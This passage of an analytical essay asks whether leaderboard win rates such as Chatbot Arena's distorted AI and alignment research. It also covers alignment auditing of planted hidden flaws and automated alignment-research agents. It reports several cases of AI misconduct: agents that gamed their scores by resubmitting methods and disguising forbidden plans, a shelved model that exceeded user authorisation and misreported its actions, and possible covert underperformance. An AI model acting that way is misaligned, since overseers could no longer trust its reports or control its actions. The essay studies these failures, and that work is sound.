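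Meta therefore put some effort into pleasing raters that it did not put into the model it released. How much effort is unknown, and so is what the team would have done instead. The case also complicates the critics' argument, because people who downloaded Llama 4 did not get the version that Meta had customised for leaderboard voters.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Two copies of the same model can receive different ratings because different voters judge them, on different prompts and against different opponents. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would overstate the average of the two by about eight points.

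The error bars on those scores extended about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points. The higher of two such scores will be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of ten about 17.

In practice the versions differ, so a developer who picks the highest score benefits partly from luck and partly from choosing a version that voters really do prefer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of each score and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the versions' true ratings. If both follow normal distributions, the highest of $N$ scores will exceed the versions' average true rating by about

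$$m_N\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Luck accounts for a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of this lead. The table uses $\sigma = 11$ and, for the versions that differ, an illustrative $\tau = 20$.

| Versions tested | Identical versions: luck | Differing versions: luck | Differing versions: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
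| 2 | 6 points | 3 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 8 points | 27 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 11 points | 35 points |

A developer who tests 27 versions of a model on Arena can keep the one that Arena's voters like best, whether or not it is better in any other way. More voting will remove the part of that version's lead that is due to luck, because a lucky version's later results will be ordinary, but it won't remove the part that reflects voters' real preference. That second part matters more for the charge that the metric drew effort away from other problems.

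Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well on Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them. The gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring one.

The researchers' simulation of private testing is less reliable. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from testing twenty in their main text. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, since testing more versions should raise the best score.

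### What developers could learn from the votes

Private tests also give developers data, because a company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one version to testing three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A model from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

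Old prompts are useful to a developer because some prompts recur. In the sample Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The prompts also reflect the interests of the site's visitors. For example, a set of 33,000 conversations that Arena released contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model on different amounts of it. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested each on MMLU.

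| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 200 Elo points, although the researchers did not try to tune the training. A developer who wants a high preference score therefore has a strong reason to use this data.

The experiment is also a small example of redirection. Each version had the same training budget, so Arena conversations displaced other examples of following instructions, mathematics, programming and writing in several languages. Testing the model on the skills those examples taught would measure what was lost. The researchers used MMLU instead, and concluded from its flat scores that the gains were specific to Arena. But, as with LLaMA and Vicuna, flat exam scores don't show that the extra wins were worthless.

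### Arena's reply

Arena disputed six of the paper's claims. The first concerned the share of data that goes to open models, which Arena said the paper had put at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from which models are counted as open. The paper's figure of just under 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

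The dispute about private testing is more substantial. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of ratings in their simulation arbitrarily, so the 100-point gain reflected that choice rather than anything that happened on the site. This is a fair criticism. Arena's own estimate is that a developer who tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical versions should be about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if many votes are draws.

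Arena added that any lasting gain must come from a substantially better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is true if "better" means that voters like the model more. Critics of win rates doubt that being liked more makes a model better in other ways, and Arena's statistics can't show whether it does.

Arena pointed out that the error bars of the two identical copies overlapped, and the 17-point gap between their scores is well within the range of chance. But a company that publishes only its best score is exploiting chance differences, so overlapping error bars do not justify the practice.

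Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI or xAI. These figures weaken the suggestions that Cohere was shut out and that all the leading companies tested heavily. But some of Cohere's tests were experiments for the paper, and the researchers found no private models from university laboratories.

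The paper had called the testing policy unstated, and Arena answered that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Yet Arena also promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules were not explicit about this. Arena also noted that the doubled win rate came from Arena-Hard, where a model is the judge, and not from human votes on Arena. The paper therefore shows that a developer can raise an automatic preference metric with little effort, but not how much the same training would raise a model's win rate among Arena's voters.

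Arena did not dispute that it showed some models more often. It said it favours the best models, whoever makes them, because this improves the site for users.

Arena also said it would clearly mark retired models, which the researchers had requested after finding that 205 models had effectively disappeared from battles while only 47 were officially listed as retired. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. The rule doesn't cover a developer who tests exactly ten. If those ten were identical and had 2,000 votes each, the highest score would start about 12 points too high.

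Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by Arena's first response, which said that it published only the score of the model a company released. He pointed out that the company could still use the scores to choose which model to release. He wanted a note beside each leading model giving the number of versions its maker had tested and the other versions' scores. Readers could then distinguish a company whose versions all did well from one that had found a single version to suit the voters.

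### How the ranking became a business

Companies may care about a leaderboard for reasons that have little to do with research. In *Gaming the Arena*, Hind (2025) studied LMArena through a technography, a close description of a technology and how people use it. He argues that such sites have grown because of a "viral" desire for attention inside and outside the AI community, and that developers need this attention to expand and sell their products. He calls developers' attempts to capture it on these sites "arena gaming."

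If Hind is right, companies' work on Arena may have taken effort from other publicity more than from other research. A company that could no longer get attention from its rank would probably seek it through another ranking or an impressive demonstration. Removing the metric would then free little effort for harder problems.

Arena incorporated in April 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that September. In LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, the company announced a $150 million investment and said that AI laboratories needed "actionable feedback on how to improve their models". According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue may not recur. In October,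 Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026) reported a new $200 million funding round and a valuation of $3.1 billion.

These sales show that developers will pay to learn what voters prefer. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, said the company competes "for the same dollar" as firms that supply human labellers. One of those firms, Mercor, had annualised revenue of more than $1 billion earlier in 2026, about ten times Arena's. If Angelopoulos is right, developers would probably have spent the money on other human feedback, not on studying how models work inside.

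Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy, although the revenue figures don't show that it has altered any rankings for them. The company is also less open than a scientific project would be. In the months after its first investment, LMArena reported that it had collected 50 million votes and released 145,000 battle records, or about three for every thousand votes. Outside researchers therefore have only a small part of the evidence on what voters reward.

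In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos tells voters that they are "guiding AI towards your values". This treats people's choices on the site as expressions of their values, which is the narrow sense of alignment. But he also describes a newer service, Agent Arena, which measures whether AI systems complete long tasks and how often they make things up. Arena is expanding into measures that depend less on which answer looks better.

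### Whether alignment researchers changed direction

The evidence from Arena covers model developers, not alignment research. An engineer who spent March 2025 preparing versions of Llama 4 might otherwise have made the model faster or better at programming. That month took effort away from the study of deceptive AI only if the engineer would otherwise have worked on it, or Meta would have funded it.

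Testing the critics' claim about alignment researchers would require sorting alignment papers from 2022 to 2026 by topic. The number of papers on preference training could then be compared with the numbers in three other areas: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; oversight, the study of how to help people check a model's work; and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. Arena's records count battles and models, so they can't show whether these areas shrank or grew relative to preference work.

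Such a count would need careful interpretation. Suppose a field grew from 100 papers a year to 400 while its interpretability papers grew from 20 to 60. Interpretability would have tripled, but its share would have fallen from 20% to 15%. Koch and Peterson treated a steady rate of publication in a growing field as a loss of relevance, and by that standard a critic could call the falling share a form of neglect. A defender could answer that nobody had left interpretability and that three times as much of it was being done. Choosing between these readings would require knowing where the researchers who wrote the other new papers came from.

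Sorting the papers is also difficult. Wen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, for example, optimised models for preference scores to study how that goes wrong. Labelling their papers as preference research would count some of the critics' best evidence as part of the work they criticise, but labelling them as oversight research would understate the amount of preference work.

Following individual researchers would be more informative. If people who had published on oversight in 2021 were writing about win rates by 2024, and oversight research had stalled, the critics would have a strong case. Wentworth's account is also a reason to check whether, among grants of similar size, funders more often renewed those whose applicants had promised a higher win rate.

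A few careers are already documented, but they belong to prominent people and are not a fair sample. Leike and Christiano both moved between preference work and the harder problems, so not everyone who takes up preference work stays in it permanently. But people who did stay would be less likely to write essays about why.

A metric could also affect which research has influence without changing what researchers study. OpenAI already had people working on problems related to sycophancy when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o. A count of papers would have suggested that this safety research was healthy, but it would not have shown that OpenAI gave more weight to preference data when deciding whether to launch.

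### What would have happened without the metric

Even a clear shift toward preference research in 2023 would have at least two possible explanations. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed companies how many people wanted a helpful chatbot. Arena and MT-Bench followed within about eight months and made preferences easy to measure. Both gave researchers a reason to work on pleasing users, and they came too close together for us to separate their effects by dates alone.

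Demand would probably have driven much of this work anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic were training models on raters' preferences in early 2022, a year before Arena existed. A company with millions of users can also measure their preferences without a public leaderboard. OpenAI relied on feedback from its own users for the GPT-4o update that went wrong.

However, demand for a model doesn't always match its Arena ranking. OpenRouter, a service that lets people and companies switch easily between models, ranks them by how much text they process. At the end of April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first on OpenRouter for the month, but Willison noted that it was only 20th on Arena. OpenRouter's users also consider price, and one large customer can greatly affect the ranking. Still, the gap suggests that a company trying to please OpenRouter's users would have made somewhat different choices from one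 trying to please Arena's voters. The metric may have affected which users developers tried to satisfy, even if they would have wanted to satisfy users anyway.

Academic researchers offer a better test, because most of them have no chatbot to sell. If they moved toward preference training mainly after cheap model judges appeared, and moved fastest in subjects where a judge was available, demand for chatbots would be a weaker explanation. Demand could still explain the shift, since companies fund academics and later hire their students. Arena's leaderboards for particular languages and tasks allow another comparison. Because Arena added them at different times, one could check whether developers' work on each subject increased after its leaderboard opened, relative to subjects that did not yet have one.

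An easy metric may also recruit people who later move to other problems. Imagine that it draws 10 researchers out of oversight and brings 60 newcomers into preference training. If 20 of the newcomers later move to oversight, that area gains 10 people overall. But if 15 of those 20 would have gone straight into oversight without the metric, the area ends up 5 people short. Either way, oversight has fewer people in the years before the newcomers move. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with faults appearing in time to study them, can tolerate that delay. Soares expects a sudden jump in capability, and on his view researchers who arrive after the jump are too late to help.

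## Whether an imperfect metric is better than none

Researchers who agree on every known fault of win rates can still disagree about whether alignment research would be better off without them. Sam Marks of Anthropic and Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, had this argument about a different metric on the Alignment Forum in August 2025, and much of what they said applies to win rates too.

### A score for finding hidden flaws

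Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, complains that alignment researchers struggle to say what they are trying to do. Someone who designs neural networks can say she wants a model to predict text better with the same amount of computing. An alignment researcher says she wants AI systems to behave as their developers intend, and then has to explain that fixing sycophancy may or may not count as progress, depending on how the fix works. Marks thinks this vagueness makes it hard to recruit people and to know which research deserves more investment. By default, he says, a project gets "one bit of supervision", which is whether people like the finished paper.

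Marks's proposal concerns alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or unwanted behaviors. Researchers train a flaw into a model and give the model to an AI agent that isn't told what the flaw is. The agent can question the model, search its training data or use other tools. Researchers repeat the audit many times with and without a given tool to measure how much it raises the agent's success rate. Marks would define an auditing researcher's job as building tools that raise this rate on a standard set of tests.

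This success rate avoids the main objection to win rates because the researchers know which flaw they planted, so a persuasive but mistaken report counts as a failure. But the planted flaws may not resemble the ones that matter. Marks had only one high-quality model for open-ended audits, and it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. He also feared that researchers would develop tools that work only on planted flaws, as happened with the detector that Wen and colleagues tested. As one remedy, he suggests running the agents on models whose faults were discovered after release, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

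Two other researchers raised doubts in the comments. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that simply probing current models' behaviour works well because they are bad at keeping secrets, but he doesn't expect it to work on the systems that worry him most. Fabien Roger expected most methods to find a given flaw either nearly always or almost never. He therefore cared much more about finding a method that clearly works on a case where the others fail than about raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. If he is right, auditing will not progress through the small, steady gains that papers on preference training report.

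*AuditBench* (2026) later released a set of 56 models that had planted behaviours. Tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the auditing agent, which did best with tools that use only a model's outputs. In Marks's earlier test on a single model, tools for inspecting the model's internals had been among the most useful. The larger set of tests therefore qualified an encouraging result about interpretability, as a good metric should be able to do. The agent's success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, much as a win rate varies with the baseline.

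### Ngo's objection

Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He holds that great science introduces new concepts, and that nobody can score those on a scale designed for the old ones. He thinks alignment is a serious problem partly because machine learning has pursued scores instead of explanations of how AI systems think. He wants newcomers to believe that their job is to understand misalignment better than anyone else, not to optimise a proxy somebody else designed. He argues that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. In his view, newcomers who feel unsure what to work on are responding correctly to a confusing field.

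He argues from the history of science that nobody could easily have listed in advance the open problems that Darwin's theory would solve in biology, or that special relativity would solve in physics. If physicists had agreed on a score after Galileo, they would have lost most of the later progress, because they would not have known which number to raise. An outsider might have told Einstein that his thought experiments about riding on light beams were too confusing and unquantifiable to help the field grow.

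In reply, Marks gave the example of the physicists of 1945, who showed their insights were real by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He added that reinforcement learning researchers who compete on scores have gained deep insights into exploration and learning.

These examples concern different stages of research. The bomb confirmed a theory that physicists already had, while Darwin and Einstein were still looking for theirs. The orbit of Mercury involves both stages. Astronomers had measured its departure from Newton's predictions decades before Einstein explained it with general relativity, so the measurement helped physicists recognise a good theory. But anyone who only wanted to shrink the discrepancy could have proposed an unseen planet, as some astronomers did.

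Marks also agreed with Ngo that bad metrics are worse than none. He was defending one metric that he had thought about at length, not asking everyone to invent their own, and he pointed out that Ngo's arguments would count equally against proposing any concrete problem. This is a fair reply, but once somebody solves a concrete problem, others usually have a reason to move on, whereas researchers can keep raising a score for years. Marks regards that as an advantage, but for Ngo it would mean that a badly chosen score misleads people for longer.

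### Judgement as the alternative

Researchers without a metric still have to choose what to work on, and they usually rely on their own judgement or their colleagues'. Leike thought colleagues' judgement was a flawed guide because alignment researchers disagree so much. Marks adds that relying on it makes the field dependent on a few leading figures, who have limited time and may be wrong.

Ngo thinks science works because researchers judge ideas against reality instead of by their peers' opinions, so he doesn't want consensus to guide research either. For him, the objective test of a theory is whether it makes powerful new predictions. This is close to Lakatos's standard, and it suits subjects where predictions are easy to check. In alignment they often aren't, and people who can't evaluate a theory for themselves will end up trusting someone who claims to be able to. *Why I’m optimistic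 about our alignment approach* similarly argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else to use the solution.

Leike also planned to evaluate AI research assistants by which of their answers alignment researchers prefer. That would be a preference metric with experts as the raters. It would quantify peer judgement but keep its faults, since the results would not reveal a blind spot that all the experts shared.

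A metric that is less accurate than good judgement can still be more useful if it lets researchers test many more ideas. Suppose the true quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, and a researcher scores n ideas and keeps the one that scores best. The expected gain in quality, in standard deviations, is the score's correlation with quality multiplied by the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The correlations in the table are illustrative.

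| Standard used | Correlation with quality | Ideas compared | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.5 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Metric | 0.2 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Metric | 0.2 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Metric | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.65 |
| Metric | −0.2 | 1,000 | −0.65 |

A poor metric outperforms good judgement only after several hundred trials, and if it is negatively correlated with its target, more trials make things worse. The table also assumes that the correlation stays the same however hard researchers select, but Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation gives reason to doubt this. The table can't represent Ngo's deeper worry that people busy comparing ideas on one scale won't think of an idea that the scale can't measure.

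The best standard also depends on the kind of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check from "conceptual" research, which makes no testable predictions yet, so people can judge it only by thinking about whether its arguments are good. Conceptual research includes accounts of dangers that nobody can study yet and the overall case that a new system is safe. Carlsmith thinks people, including those in his own field, have a poor record of settling such questions by argument. Research can also change category, as when researchers tested some of the early conceptual proposals for AI-assisted oversight.

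Carlsmith distinguishes research that can be checked just by seeing whether a number went up from ordinary science, where people must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether a theory fits the results. Finding out whether a higher win rate means a better-aligned model takes ordinary science, even though anyone can see whether the win rate has risen. A team can publish the number without doing that work.

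*Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using research that experiments can check to improve how people evaluate the rest. For instance, researchers could insert deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure how often a method of AI-assisted review catches them. The catch rate would measure the quality of the review, not the philosophy. If this works, metrics could help even with conceptual research, although a reviewer who catches planted mistakes might still miss natural ones.

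### Automated researchers and ten measured failures

A metric matters more when AI agents can test hundreds of ideas against it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and hiding uncertainty.

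For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing its next method before seeing any scores for it. It trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The rules forbade training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers, and a monitor inspected the code.

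The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. On each, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

They then took the geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although its ordinary average is 57%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

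For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated multi-turn audit designed to provoke misconduct, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. This suggests that several imperfect metrics from different sources can be a good guide where one of them alone would be misleading.

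Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

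The people could not test and revise their ideas, however, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods. Even if all 150 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about 2.6 standard errors above the average by chance. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made little difference, but every agent had access to a survey of published research, so the experiment doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. People had also chosen the failures and the benchmarks.

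In an early trial on a much larger model, an agent built from Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to raise an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Meta had used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2's chat models. The trial is weaker evidence than the ten main experiments because Petri was used for both the target and the reported score, whereas the agents in the main experiments did not optimise for the audit.

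Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which exploits noise in the scores, as private testing on Arena can. In others, an agent imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers excluded these results, and only one of the 39 had reached the top three on its leaderboard.

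The objection to win rates applies only partly to these benchmarks, because fixed rules decide some of the scores. Other scores come from a model judge, and an agent could learn to produce whatever that judge scores highly. In the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper drops the word "objective", which is sensible because fallible humans selected the benchmarks.

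The study also covers only problems that researchers already know how to measure, which is the habit Wentworth criticises. Chen and colleagues say that their results on these ten failures may not carry over to harder tasks, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. They acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. They also say that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

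On those harder tasks, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that AI agents' mistakes will be concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to catch, because optimisation removes the mistakes they notice. This applies the critics' argument about raters to research itself. Some early evidence suggests problems even with measurable tasks. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics often failed to capture the intent of the task and that people who read the long logs often misunderstood them. In a project on training strong models with weaker supervisors, Anthropic found that its agents gamed the score in unexpected ways. It concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing metrics that agents can optimise without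 overfitting.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It tended to go beyond what users had authorised, and it did not always accurately report what it had done. It had also become better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits and still have it push through obstacles.

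OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o update because users liked it in trials. This time, tests of conduct stopped the release of a more capable model. A rater who sees only a model's report may rate it highly even if it falsely claims that the work is complete. A test that compares the report with the model's actions can catch the false claim, which a win rate would miss.

People can still draw overly broad conclusions from such tests. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* had called GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol based on a new set of evaluations. The review *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objected to drawing general conclusions about alignment from results on mundane tasks. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* added that a model may score better on alignment tests while its written reasoning becomes harder to monitor. OpenAI conceded, in a passage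 Transformer quotes, that it would probably not notice if the model covertly underperformed.

OpenAI's next steps could also weaken the tests. It will keep the same base model, look for the cause of the problem and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If those rewards come from the tests that exposed the fault, a better score may show only that the model has learned to pass them. OpenAI would then need different tests to find out whether the model had become more honest.

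### When a flawed metric helps

A flawed metric is much safer when researchers can detect its errors by other means. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, autopilots did exactly what their specifications required while aircraft flew into terrain. Only specialists from outside the engineering programme, who studied how people use machines, identified problems such as pilots' confusion about which mode the automation was in.

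Researchers have found errors in win rates by independent means, as when Wen and colleagues compared people's verdicts with known answers. But such checks were not routine in preference research. Yang and colleagues, for example, used three benchmarks that all depend on model judges and may therefore share the judges' faults. A hidden benchmark with known answers, like the ones some of Chen and colleagues' agents faced, would have been a better check than a third set of preferences.

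Finding an error helps only if people replace the metric or stop relying on it for the purpose where it failed. The record is mixed. Leike moved to automated auditing, and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy. OpenAI also revised its newer measures quickly. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI (2026) records updates to some alignment evaluations within three weeks of the launch. Maintainers of preference metrics mostly repaired them by correcting for length and style. Lee and colleagues and Haldar and colleagues still used AlpacaEval in 2026, two years after a constant, irrelevant answer had scored highly on it.

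This delay is understandable because researchers who abandon a shared metric can no longer compare their results with earlier ones, so the metric becomes harder to give up as more people use it. Researchers could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what would disqualify a metric, such as giving a high score to a useless answer, and by reporting the old and new metrics together for a while.

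A flawed metric also does less harm when researchers can earn recognition in other ways. Koch and Peterson's history supports this, since several approaches to AI flourished alongside benchmarks while researchers also valued other qualities. Alignment research as a whole also recognises other kinds of work. Gao and colleagues, for example, contributed by showing how optimisation fails rather than by raising a win rate. Preference training offers fewer alternatives, because readers expect a new method to win more comparisons, and a company that wants publicity from Arena needs a high rank.

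Agents judged almost entirely by a score can settle on one kind of method, as Chen and colleagues' agents did for two failures. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. This was partly because the agents had read the same literature, and on other failures they did switch approaches when a new one worked better. The researchers then ran two more searches in which methods also had to satisfy a judge of novelty. The novel methods did at least as well as the earlier ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the earlier one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.
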